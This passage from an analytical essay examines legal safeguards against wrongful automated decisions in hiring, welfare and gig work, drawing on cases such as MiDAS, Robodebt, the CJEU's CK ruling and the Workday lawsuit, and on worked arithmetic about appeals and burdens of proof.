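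Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. *Null Compliance* explains that the law relies on complaints, gives the department that enforces it no power to start investigations, and doesn't let applicants sue. Kelley and Rogers, in *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace*, report that the department had received no complaints as of 2024. They call this predictable because there was little evidence that employers were using such tools. Some complaints may also have failed to reach the department. When the New York State Comptroller's auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% were misrouted and never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

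The department also missed problems in audits it did examine. It reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

An employer therefore had little reason to publish a bad result. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, but a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios it found were above 0.8.

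Existing discrimination law already applies to AI tools, so Kelley and Rogers doubt that laws of this kind are needed. But a rejected applicant can hardly bring a discrimination claim without knowing how the software treated other people. The audits could supply that information if employers had to file them in a central public archive, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

New York's experience suggests that the first stage of Green's proposal would achieve little if organisations could decide for themselves whether they had to justify a system, and if no result, however bad, could keep it out of use. It isn't a fair test of the whole proposal, because the tools didn't need anyone's approval and the employers were mostly private.

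### The people outside the sample

Suppose the delivery platform avoids all these mistakes. It draws 20 flags a day at random, investigates them properly and reinstates the innocent couriers it finds, on average two a day. It also learns that about 198 others are innocent, but not which ones. If the engineers use the results to halve the error rate, the platform will suspend 100 fewer innocent couriers tomorrow, but those it has already suspended will still be out of work.

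The platform can sometimes correct its decisions for a whole group. If it discovers that a phone mast failed, it can reopen every suspension from that district and repay the lost income. But when a customer lies about a missing meal, the error affects only one courier. Unless the lottery selects his case, he has to get someone to reopen it himself.

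## Which legal guarantees protect people whose case nobody checked?

When a platform suspends a courier because a customer lied about a missing meal, he has to find out why he was suspended, see the evidence, and persuade someone to reconsider before he gets his income back. He also has to pay his rent in the meantime. If neither side can prove what happened to the meal, one of them has to lose. If he wins, he will want the pay he missed.

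The law can help at each step, through notice of the decision and the reasons for it, access to the data, a right to contest the decision, suspensive effect, a burden of proof on whoever made the decision, and compensation. Suspensive effect means that a contested decision doesn't take effect until someone has ruled on the challenge. The later guarantees all depend on notice, because people can't use them if they never learn of the decision.

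### A right to reasons

Job applicants may never learn that software ranked them too low for anyone to read their applications, unlike couriers, who notice when their accounts close. Few lawsuits over hiring software have reached US courts. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* think this may be because many applicants don't know that employers use it.

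People who know about an automated decision still need the reasons for it. The leading European case on this is the CJEU's *CK contre Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused CK a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her a bad risk. According to the judgment, the agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which didn't explain the refusal.

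Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself, and the agency replied that its method was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in October 2019. The city of Vienna had to enforce that ruling but declined to do so. It said the agency had already explained enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that people in CK's position have a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't follow either one. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

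For a courier, such an explanation might be that the system would not have flagged him if his location signal had been missing for less than 15 minutes. He could then point out that he had been in an underground car park. It is less useful if a customer lied about him. He may learn that he would have kept his account if nobody had complained, but that doesn't help him unless he also learns which delivery the complaint was about.

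The agency can't withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, a company that wants to protect such information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

CK's case also shows that people need the data behind a decision to check the reasons they are given. Her score contradicted the decision, so she had grounds to doubt that the agency had described its real method. A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought she needed her own data, the formula, the value the agency gave to each factor, and a list of scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers. With that list, she could have checked whether the agency treated similar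 people alike. European law entitles people to a copy of their own data, but other people's data may have to go to an authority or a court instead. A courier who suspects that a platform treats people with foreign names more harshly than people with local ones may therefore need an authority or a court to make the comparison.

The right is also limited to decisions made solely by software, so a nominal human reviewer may be enough to keep it from applying. Enforcing it is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's ruling and the one from Luxembourg, and the case then still had to go back to Vienna.

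Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly deals with the first weakness. The provision, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, covers significant decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, even if a person made them. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision.

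AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, published an opinion piece arguing that this right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the older right in the GDPR. Article 86 does apply only where no other EU law already provides the right, but that still includes every case in which a person formally made the decision, which probably covers most dismissals and many loan refusals.

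Article 86's larger weakness is that it entitles people to an explanation but not to a new decision. BEUC, the European association of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant who learns that software ranked her last, and why, still needs another law that obliges the employer to reconsider.

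It's also unclear when people can start using the right. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027, so an employer might argue that nobody can use the right before then.

### Why appeals leave most errors standing

A right to contest corrects a wrong decision only if the person appeals and wins:

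wrong decisions left standing = wrong decisions × (1 − share who appeal × share of those who win)

Suppose the delivery platform wrongly suspends 200 couriers. If 20% of them (40) appeal and 70% of those (28) win, the other 172 wrongful suspensions stand.

| Share who appeal | Share of those who win | Wrongful suspensions left standing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 172 |
| 20% | 100% | 160 |
| 40% | 70% | 144 |
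| 100% | 70% | 60 |

If the platform's appeals staff never made a mistake, 12 more couriers would get their accounts back, whereas doubling the share of couriers who appeal would help 28 more. A short form in the app, a notice in the courier's own language and a generous deadline would therefore probably help more than better reviewers. At the 5% appeal rate that Cigna expected from its patients, even perfect reviewers would leave 190 of the 200 errors uncorrected.

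The published results of appeals can hide this. Suppose 20% of the 1,800 dishonest couriers also appeal, and 5% of those win. The platform then receives 400 appeals in total and grants 46. It could cite the failure of nearly nine in ten appeals as proof that its system is accurate, even though 172 innocent couriers remain suspended.

Even the 28 who win are each $1,000 short, at $100 a working day, if the platform takes two weeks to answer.

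### Who has the money during the dispute?

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* in March 1970, the US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Constitution required a hearing before welfare payments were stopped. New York City had given recipients seven days' notice and let them object in writing, but they could get a hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Court reasoned that an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits, and that having to find food each day makes it harder to fight an agency.

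The hearing could be informal, but recipients had to be able to speak in person, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. The person deciding could not be someone who had helped make the original decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU reasoned similarly about software in *La Quadrature du Net*, a ruling on the state's automated analysis of phone and location data (quoted in Adams-Prassl, 2025, *Should we ban automated decisions?*). Because such analysis always involves some error, the Court required a person to re-examine any match individually before the authorities act against anyone. The ruling doesn't bind a delivery platform, but a courier who loses his account over a gap in his location data might well ask for the same human review.

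Suspensive effect costs money, because some people who aren't entitled to payments go on receiving them. The *Goldberg* majority accepted this cost and pointed out that governments could reduce it by holding hearings quickly. Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, predicted that if officials couldn't easily stop payments, they would investigate longer before starting them, and eligible applicants would have to wait. His objection is serious because people waiting for a first payment are easy to overlook.

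Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to extend the rule to disability benefits, although people who lost them could wait more than a year for a final decision. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and how much a hearing would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. People didn't have to be poor to receive disability benefits, and the Court thought medical records would settle most cases without a hearing.

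These rulings bind governments rather than private companies, but a legislature could weigh the same things for couriers. Suppose the platform flags 2,000 couriers, 200 of them innocent, and keeps all their accounts open for one more day. The innocent couriers together earn $20,000 that they would otherwise have lost. The 1,800 dishonest ones have another day to commit fraud, so the extra day costs more than it saves if each takes more than about $11. In general, the break-even amount is

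daily income × wrong flags ÷ right flags.

If half the flags were wrong, the break-even amount would rise to $100 a day. Suspensive effect therefore costs least where the system is least accurate, which gives an organisation a reason to improve its software. The calculation also gives equal weight to a dollar lost by the platform and a dollar lost by someone behind on the rent, which the *Goldberg* majority would not have accepted.

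But if a challenge keeps the account open, every dishonest courier has a reason to make one. The platform would then have 2,000 challenges a day and need its 84 reviewers again. It could discourage challenges made only to cause delay by deciding quickly, or by withholding only the disputed payments. Even so, slow appeals would now cost the platform money too.

If a customer reports that a courier threatened her, the platform should stop him from making deliveries at once, even though the report may be false. But it can keep paying him while it investigates. Suppose the platform receives ten such reports a day and takes three days to investigate each. Paying every accused courier $100 a day during the investigation would cost $3,000 for each day's reports, a small sum for a platform with 500,000 couriers. Some of the money would go to couriers who had made threats, which many customers would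 resent, but innocent couriers could still pay their rent.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, software that could accuse people of fraud and penalise them without a staff member judging the case. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the federal appeals court for the region described how MiDAS worked, relying mostly on the claimants' allegations because there had been no trial.

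MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. According to the claimants, it sometimes created these differences itself by spreading a person's wages evenly over a quarter, so that someone who had worked for one month and then lost her job seemed to have earned money while unemployed. It then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and treated anyone who didn't answer within ten days as a fraudster. Many people no longer checked these accounts because their benefits had ended long before.

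The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 in repayment and penalties, plus interest. The accused person had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in 2017. Of the 40,195 cases that the software had decided alone, 85% involved no fraud, as did 44% of another 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part. In total, the agency had wrongly found fraud about 44,000 times.

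Human review may not explain the lower figure, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even if it explains the whole difference, staff still approved nearly 10,000 false accusations.

Claimants had a right to appeal, but they lacked a notice that reached them and a hearing before the agency took their money. A rule that protected their money only if they appealed would have done little for people who didn't know there was a decision to appeal. A letter to their current address would have helped, as would a rule against treating silence as an admission. A hearing would have helped more, because the agency would have had to produce evidence that someone had lied on purpose, and in most cases it had none.

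American law already required something close to this. The appeals court held that the right to notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property was clearly established, and it denied the officials immunity from that claim. The agency had deployed the software without building in that guarantee, and nobody stopped the system until thousands of people had paid.

The state refunded about $21 million. Some claimants had sued for damages in 2015, but Michigan's Supreme Court did not confirm until July 2022 that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The case settled for $20 million that October.

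### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme also averaged people's incomes, but its main defect was making recipients disprove the result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined how this happened and reported in July 2023.

Australian welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office mostly held figures for the whole year. A woman might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose her job and receive benefits until June. The system would divide her income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and calculate a debt as if she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income.

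The department then asked her to explain the difference. She might need years-old payslips from an employer that had since closed. If she couldn't find them or didn't reply, the department used the average. It often added a 10% recovery fee, and it could pass the debt to collectors or take her tax refund.

The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. Suppose half of the 200 wrongly suspended couriers can't prove that they delivered the meal because the restaurant kept no records. If couriers have to prove their innocence, those 100 will lose even if they all appeal and the reviewers never make a mistake. If the platform has to prove fraud, they'll win, but so will dishonest couriers if the platform's only evidence against them is a flag. It seems fair that an organisation that designs the system and keeps the records should bear the consequences of gaps in those records.

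Australian law already required the government to establish that a debt existed, and an average couldn't do that. Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled this in March 2017. The department accepted that it had lost individual cases like this one and carried on as before. It didn't appeal to a higher level, where the ruling would have been public, and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions at this level, so other recipients never learned that the argument worked.

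The scheme ended only after a recipient, Deanna Amato, took her case to the Federal Court. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and later that month conceded that her debt was invalid. In June 2021, the same court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

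The government refunded the money and paid a further A$112 million, which would be less than A$300 each if shared equally among those who had paid. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew about the scheme's legal problems.

People had the right to appeal here too, and appeals succeeded. To protect people, the law would have had to require the department to prove its case before it sent out a demand, not only when someone challenged it.

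### Can people recover lost income?

The courier who gets his account back may have to sue for the two weeks' pay he lost. The GDPR entitles him to compensation if the platform violated the regulation and this harmed him. But a mistaken decision doesn't always violate it, because the platform might have informed him correctly, offered a review and still believed the wrong person.

He can't expect much from the company that made the software either. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and its preamble excludes claims based only on financial loss or discrimination. If the brakes on a courier's electric bicycle fail and he breaks his leg, the manufacturer may have to pay for the wages he loses. If he loses the same wages because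 faulty software wrongly flagged him for fraud, he gets nothing under the directive, unless perhaps it causes him a medically recognised psychological injury.

American law may make software companies liable in a different way. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. He sued Workday in 2023. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer, but the court let the case continue on the theory that the company acts as its customers' agent, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than others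 without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it.

No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked her to approve a class action over race, sex, age and disability that could include millions of applicants. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age group. She plans to hear arguments about the class action in March 2027.

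*The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that the plaintiffs claim a gap of more than 18 standard deviations between the actual and expected rejections of Black applicants. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a gap, but its size in percentage points depends on the number of applicants. If a tool rejected about 80% of applicants, 18 standard deviations would mean a difference in rejection rates of about one percentage point between two groups of a million people each, or ten points between two groups of 10,000.

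The plaintiffs also point out that many rejections came at night or at weekends, which suggests that no person was involved. This is weaker evidence, since an employer could write its rejections during working hours and send them later.

Workday's defence depends partly on human oversight. It says that its customers make the decisions and set up the software in different ways, and that nobody has shown its tools scored most of the applications. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) argues that institutions avoid responsibility by saying either that the system acted alone or that a person in the loop made the decision, whichever suits them. Workday's account may still be true, and if a recruiter ignored the scores, they didn't cause the rejection. But applicants don't know whether that happened, although the employers do.

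Age claims face an extra legal problem. HR Dive reports that Workday argues US age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and that two federal appeals courts have taken that view.

Even if the applicants won, the court would still have to decide how much each of them had lost. Suppose a tool unfairly removes 100 of 200 equally good candidates for a single job that pays $50,000 a year. Each of the 100 lost a one-in-200 chance of the job, worth about $250 of the first year's pay, which is too little for a lawyer to take on one applicant's case by itself.

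### The burden on the person harmed

To use any of these rights, people who have just lost their income must read the notice, understand the explanation, gather evidence, meet the deadline and perhaps go to court. Those who most need the money are often least able to do this, so the guarantees may mainly help people with savings and confidence. The MiDAS and Robodebt cases support this objection, because people could appeal in both and the government still collected large sums from people who owed nothing.

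One reply is to correct similar cases automatically, as the platform could after a phone mast fails. Suppose one courier's appeal reveals a fault that caused 100 of the 200 wrongful suspensions. The platform would correct all 100, and ordinary appeals would correct 14 of the other 100, leaving 86 errors instead of 172.

Robodebt shows that this is possible and why it needs legal force. The government eventually identified hundreds of thousands of people and refunded most of them without individual claims. But it already had the same records in March 2017, when it lost the case before Carney. An organisation that can quietly settle one case has little reason to look for others like it. A law could require it to search for the same error after each successful appeal and report the result to a regulator.

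Collective claims spread the cost of proof over many people. Mobley's lawyers argue that individual lawsuits are unrealistic because they are expensive and complex (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*), and with $250 at stake per application they are surely right. But a group needs something in common. That was easy to find in Robodebt, where one unlawful method produced all the debts. Workday argues that its customers' hiring decisions are too different. If that argument succeeds, a software company could weaken collective claims by letting each customer adjust the settings, even if most customers never do.

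These claims also take a long time to pay out, so they help more with recovering lost wages than with paying this month's rent. Still, the prospect of a large payment may make an organisation more careful before it acts.

Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to complain, and can demand records that a courier will never see. Adams-Prassl suggests replacing broad bans on automated decisions with rules for particular fields. These rules could let individuals challenge decisions and require regular reviews of a system's overall effects. Such a review would have been useful in Michigan, where the agency only had to examine a few hundred fraud findings to discover that most were false.

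But a regulator needs information and the freedom to use it. Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 but didn't stop it, and the Royal Commission later found that officials had misled him. In the United States, the federal agency for equal employment supported Mobley early in his case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025, President Trump ordered that agency and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Rejected applicants can still bring the claim in private lawsuits, but they have to pay for the experts themselves.

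## How far can employment protections take the place of human review?

Rejected applicants who sue over biased software have to find out how it treated thousands of other people. An employee protected against unfair dismissal has an easier task, because the employer must justify the dismissal whether a manager or a program selected him. For example, a warehouse employee's scanner might lose its connection for 40 minutes a day, causing software to record him as idle. To challenge his dismissal, he wouldn't need to know how the software calculated his score. If his employer dismissed him without asking about the gaps, it would struggle to show that it had a valid reason and followed a fair procedure.

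The employer therefore has a financial reason to catch the mistake first. Suppose software at a British company recommends 100 dismissals a year, ten of them wrongly. If a reviewer who costs £60 an hour spends half an hour on each case, the company pays £3,000 a year. If the reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes, the company avoids six of the ten mistaken dismissals. According to the UK government's *Factsheet* on unfair dismissal, the median tribunal award in 2023/24 was £6,746. The review pays for itself if more than about 7% of wrongly dismissed employees would otherwise win that much, even without counting the company's legal fees.

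The company may also find a cheaper way to prevent errors, such as repairing the scanners. Dismissal law mostly lets the employer choose how to do this and makes it pay for the errors that remain. A reviewer who approves everything saves the employer nothing, because wrongly dismissed employees can still bring claims.

Most employees in New York City work "at will". The New York City Comptroller's *Open for Business* (2025) explains that their employers can dismiss them for any reason that doesn't break laws against discrimination or retaliation, and don't have to tell them the reason. An employer that relies on the faulty scanner to dismiss an at-will worker has usually acted lawfully, and the only consequence it faces for the mistake is having to find a replacement.

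A duty to review the decision doesn't fully make up for this. California's SB 947 will require a person to corroborate a score if the employer primarily relied on it, but an accurate score may not be a good reason for dismissal. An at-will employer could confirm that someone packs 1% fewer parcels than a colleague and dismiss her for it.

### Reasons the employer has to defend

British employees currently need two years' service before they can bring an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 will reduce this to six months on 1 January 2027, a date that regulations have fixed, according to Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). The UK government estimates that 6.3 million employees have been in their jobs for between six months and two years. These employees will also gain the right to request written reasons for a dismissal, and some may learn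 from those reasons that software was involved.

The Act also removes the cap on compensation, which is now £123,543 or a year's pay, whichever is lower. Few awards come near the cap, and the Department for Business and Trade says that claimants will still have to show their actual and projected losses. A warehouse employee who finds similar work within a month won't recover much, however unfair the software's decision was.

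During the first six months of a job, an employer can still let software choose which recruits to dismiss, as long as the employer doesn't discriminate or break another rule that applies from the first day. About 40% of British businesses use probationary periods, and the vast majority of these periods last six months or less. Many recruits will therefore have little protection while their employer is deciding whether to keep them.

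New York City has made an exception to at-will employment for fast-food workers. Since July 2021, a fast-food employer has needed just cause or a genuine economic reason to dismiss someone who has completed a 30-day probation. The employer must explain the dismissal in writing and, for minor faults, must first give the worker several warnings and a chance to improve.

The Comptroller describes a Starbucks worker in Brooklyn who was fired for falsifying a time record after recording a start time of 6:45 but entering the shop at 7:06. The worker had arrived at 6:45 but had to wait outside because company rules didn't allow anyone to open a shop alone. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found that the firing broke the law. As with the warehouse scanner, a reviewer who checked only the records would have confirmed the 21-minute gap.

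The New York law also covers cuts in hours of 15% or more, which dismissal rules usually don't cover. If scheduling software cuts a worker's hours from 30 a week to 25, the employer needs the same justification as for a dismissal. A cut to 26 hours falls just below the 15% threshold.

Starbucks agreed in December 2025 to pay $38 million over violations of New York City's scheduling rules, including unjustified cuts in hours. The settlement covered more than 15,000 workers. It pays $50 for each week worked, so someone who had worked there for 78 weeks would receive $3,900 (City of New York, 2025). Because the payment is based on length of service, workers don't have to prove how many hours they lost.

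### Few claims end in a ruling

Individual cases under the fast-food law have been much rarer. From 2021 to 2024, the city obtained about $185,900 in restitution and penalties for 48 workers. Restaurants in New York lose about 17% of their workers each quarter, including those who resign. If fast-food restaurants lose staff at the same rate, about 12,800 people leave them each quarter. The small number of cases could mean that the law deterred most unfair dismissals, or that most people who suffered one never complained.

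Australia publishes fuller figures for employees. From October to December 2025, they lodged 4,841 unfair dismissal applications with the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, according to its *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025*. In the same quarter, 4,030 cases ended without a decision. The Commission found 33 dismissals unfair and 17 fair, and ordered reinstatement six times.

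The six orders show that the law rarely gives people their jobs back. They don't measure how many people got anything from their claims, because most of these disputes probably ended in a settlement or a withdrawn claim. Cases that reached a judgment took 110 days on average. Someone who earned $100 a working day would have lost about $7,900 in pay over that time.

Tribunals, like an employer's reviewers, have limited capacity. In May 2026, the Fair Work Commission (2026) called the growth in its caseload "unsustainable" and said more people were arriving without a lawyer or other representative. According to a message published by DEWR, Australia's employment department, the Commission's workload was predicted to rise by more than 70% in three years. If employers automate more dismissals and leave tribunals to find the mistakes, employees will wait longer for a remedy.

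### Protection for people who work through an app

Couriers usually work as independent contractors, so ordinary dismissal law doesn't protect them. Some governments have written separate rules on deactivation. Seattle's ordinance requires platforms to tell workers in writing what can get their accounts deactivated, and these grounds must be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. A platform may not close an account solely because of a number calculated from customer ratings, according to *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court. To close an account, the platform must also investigate and find that the worker broke its policy.

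Suppose a delivery platform automatically closes any account whose average rating falls below 4.6 out of 5. A courier could drop below 4.6 because a restaurant on his route serves its food cold. Seattle's ordinance bars platforms from closing an account for a low rating alone, so it would protect him even if no reviewer noticed that the restaurant was at fault.

But few couriers can count on the ordinance yet. The city can't enforce its ban on unwarranted deactivations until 1 June 2027, and it doesn't cover ride-hail drivers. Uber and Instacart argued that having to write such policies violated their freedom of speech, but the appeals court rejected that argument in March 2026. In October it replaced its reasoning with narrower grounds and still upheld the law, as Morse (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Drops Speech Holding In Seattle Gig Worker Ruling*. A former DoorDash driver filed a proposed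 class action under the ordinance in June, according to Adlin (2026) in *DoorDash Sued For Kicking Off Seattle Drivers Without Notice*.

New York City's rules have met more resistance. In July 2026, a federal judge blocked a law that would have required ride-hailing companies to give drivers 14 days' notice, except in cases of egregious misconduct. He thought the law was probably unconstitutional because it severely interfered with the companies' contracts in order to benefit a narrow group of drivers, according to CNA's *Uber, Lyft win court block on NYC law requiring notice*.

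A separate law for delivery workers is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires 120 days' notice of a permanent deactivation, a reason, and an independent appeal, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (2026). Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued in October to stop it. They argue that detailed reasons would help dishonest couriers avoid detection and could reveal which customer had complained. Both risks are real, but an independent appeals body could examine the sensitive evidence in confidence, much as European courts can with trade secrets.

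Judging by the companies' own figures, such a body could manage the work. Instacart says it deactivated about 5% of its workers in the past year, or about 600 people in the city, and Amazon says it deactivated about 2.9%, or 2,100. If all 2,700 appealed and each appeal took two hours, four full-time staff could hear them.

Since 2025, people in Australia who have worked through a platform for at least six months have been able to challenge an unfair deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, which has already issued decisions under these rules. Before deactivating a worker, the platform must send a preliminary notice with enough information for the worker to respond.

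In a 2026 case, the Commission ordered Uber to reinstate a driver whose account the company had closed after passengers accused him of dangerous driving, sexual comments and touching a passenger without consent. Information Age's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* reports that Uber's preliminary notice referred to "multiple instances of discrimination", and that the Commission found Uber's notices too vague. When the driver asked for details of some complaints, Uber's chatbot gave what the Commission called "nonsensical" replies. After an earlier complaint, Uber had told him it had conducted a review, but it showed the Commission no evidence of what that review involved.

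The Commission ruled that Uber hadn't investigated properly or told the driver enough to defend himself. It didn't find him innocent, and he may have done some of what passengers said he did. Uber says it sometimes avoids asking for more evidence so as not to retraumatise the people who complain. It appealed, apparently in the same case, and argued that the Commission was demanding proof when the rules require only a reasonable belief, according to Head Topics' *Uber appeals against order to reinstate driver after 16 misconduct allegations*.

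Uber's objection is stronger here than in a dispute over faked deliveries, because wrongly reinstating a violent driver could get a passenger hurt, while wrongly reinstating a dishonest courier loses the platform money. The Australian government has since changed the rules so that platforms can describe allegations of sexual harassment in general terms. This protects complainants, but an innocent driver who doesn't know which journey an allegation concerns will have trouble finding the dashcam recording that would clear him.

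Other claims have failed for simpler reasons. One driver lost his Uber account on 3 May 2026, five days before he reached six months of work. The Commission therefore had no power to consider whether the decision was fair, according to Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026). In another case summarised by Fair Work Mate, a courier who had delivered food since 2018 lost because Uber had followed the required procedure after three complaints about his driving. The courts offer only a narrow further check. In November 2026, the Federal Court rejected an Uber driver's AI-assisted arguments because they revealed no jurisdictional error, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026).

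### Bargaining over the system

A worker can bring a claim only after losing the job or account, but workers' representatives can try to change the system earlier. Human Rights Watch explains that the EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to inform and consult these representatives before introducing automated systems or substantially changing them.

A change to the system can protect more people than reviewing its decisions. On the imaginary delivery platform, the stricter evidence rule described earlier would spare 140 innocent couriers a day if representatives won it, while 84 reviewers working under the old rule cleared 120. The stricter rule would also leave 660 more dishonest couriers at work, compared with the 90 the reviewers reinstated by mistake, so the platform would probably resist it. A duty to consult would still allow the platform to refuse the change after listening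 to the representatives.

According to the Comptroller, most just-cause protection in New York comes from agreements between unions and employers. An agreement that requires a good reason for every dismissal already binds the employer when software recommends one, even if the negotiators knew nothing about algorithmic management. It may give workers less protection when software sets shifts or monitors staff, unless the union has also bargained over those uses. Only 13.7% of private-sector workers in the city belong to a union, so most have nobody to negotiate for them.

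### When the decision is accurate

Suppose a company installs software that can do the work of 60 customer service agents, and dismisses all 60. A reviewer could spend a day on each dismissal without finding an error, because the company no longer needs the agents. If the company kept some of them, review could help with the choice of whom to dismiss, but it couldn't replace the income of those who lost their jobs.

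New York's fast-food law requires employers that lay people off for economic reasons to start with the newest workers. An employer therefore can't let a score decide whom to lay off, and it has little to review. It also can't choose to keep a talented recruit, and young workers lose most of the jobs. The employer must also document its economic hardship, which might be difficult for a profitable restaurant that replaced its cashiers with ordering screens. Laid-off workers have a right to reinstatement at the company's other open locations.

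Elsewhere, the law usually controls how an employer makes someone redundant more than whether it may. In the Australian figures, the Fair Work Commission dismissed ten claims in one quarter because the redundancy was genuine. Procedure can still matter, though. Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026) reports that an employee won his case after the company had already decided to end his employment. If the company consulted him only after deciding, he had no chance to suggest other work he could do.

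California relies on notice. Employers at establishments with at least 75 people must already give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff (50 or more people within 30 days). From 1 January 2027, SB 951 will require a special notice if AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused the layoff, according to the National Law Review. The notice must list the number and location of affected jobs, the tasks the employer will automate, and the kind of technology it will use.

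The law doesn't restrict the layoff or require any payment for it. According to a second article in the National Law Review, the state will publish summaries of the notices, which could provide a rare public count of jobs that employers say they automated. The count will probably be too low. An employer doesn't have to give notice if it lays off 49 people in a month or stops replacing those who leave. Larger employers may blame weak demand when automation was also a cause, and outsiders will find it hard to prove them wrong.

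Severance pay helps even when the employer made no mistake, because workers don't have to show that the decision was unfair. Suppose software costs £10,000 a year and replaces an employee who earns £30,000. If the employer has to pay two weeks' wages for each of her ten years of service, she receives about £11,500. The employer saves £20,000 a year, so it recovers that sum in about seven months. The payment would give her time to look for work but would rarely change the employer's decision.

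Income support can reach people whom no employer has to compensate, including a courier who is waiting for an appeal. If he normally earned $100 a day and the support replaced 60% of that from the first day, a wrongful suspension would cost him $40 a day. Taxpayers would bear the other $60, and the platform would have no more reason than before to avoid the mistake. A government could solve this by charging the platform for the support whenever an appeal succeeded. The courier would also depend on a benefit agency, which might use software to make its own decisions. Michigan's MiDAS system, for example, wrongly accused people of fraud when they had gone to the state for income support.

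### What do these protections cost?

If dismissing people becomes harder, employers will probably dismiss fewer of them, but they may also hire more cautiously. Total employment could therefore rise or fall. Staff turnover will probably fall, which helps people who have jobs but may make it harder for others to get one.

The New York Comptroller found no sign that the fast-food law had reduced employment. The number of fast-food workers rose by 18%, from 64,617 in the third quarter of 2021, when the law took effect, to 76,291 at the end of 2024. But the pandemic had depressed the starting figure, and the later figure was still slightly below the 2017 to 2019 average of 76,802.

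Without a comparison group, these numbers can't show what would have happened without the law. If employment would otherwise have reached 78,000, the law reduced employment by about 1,700 jobs, and if it would have reached 75,000, the law added about 1,300. A comparison with fast-food restaurants in a similar city would be more informative. The Comptroller also supports the law and wants the city to extend it to all employees, so an independent study would be more persuasive.

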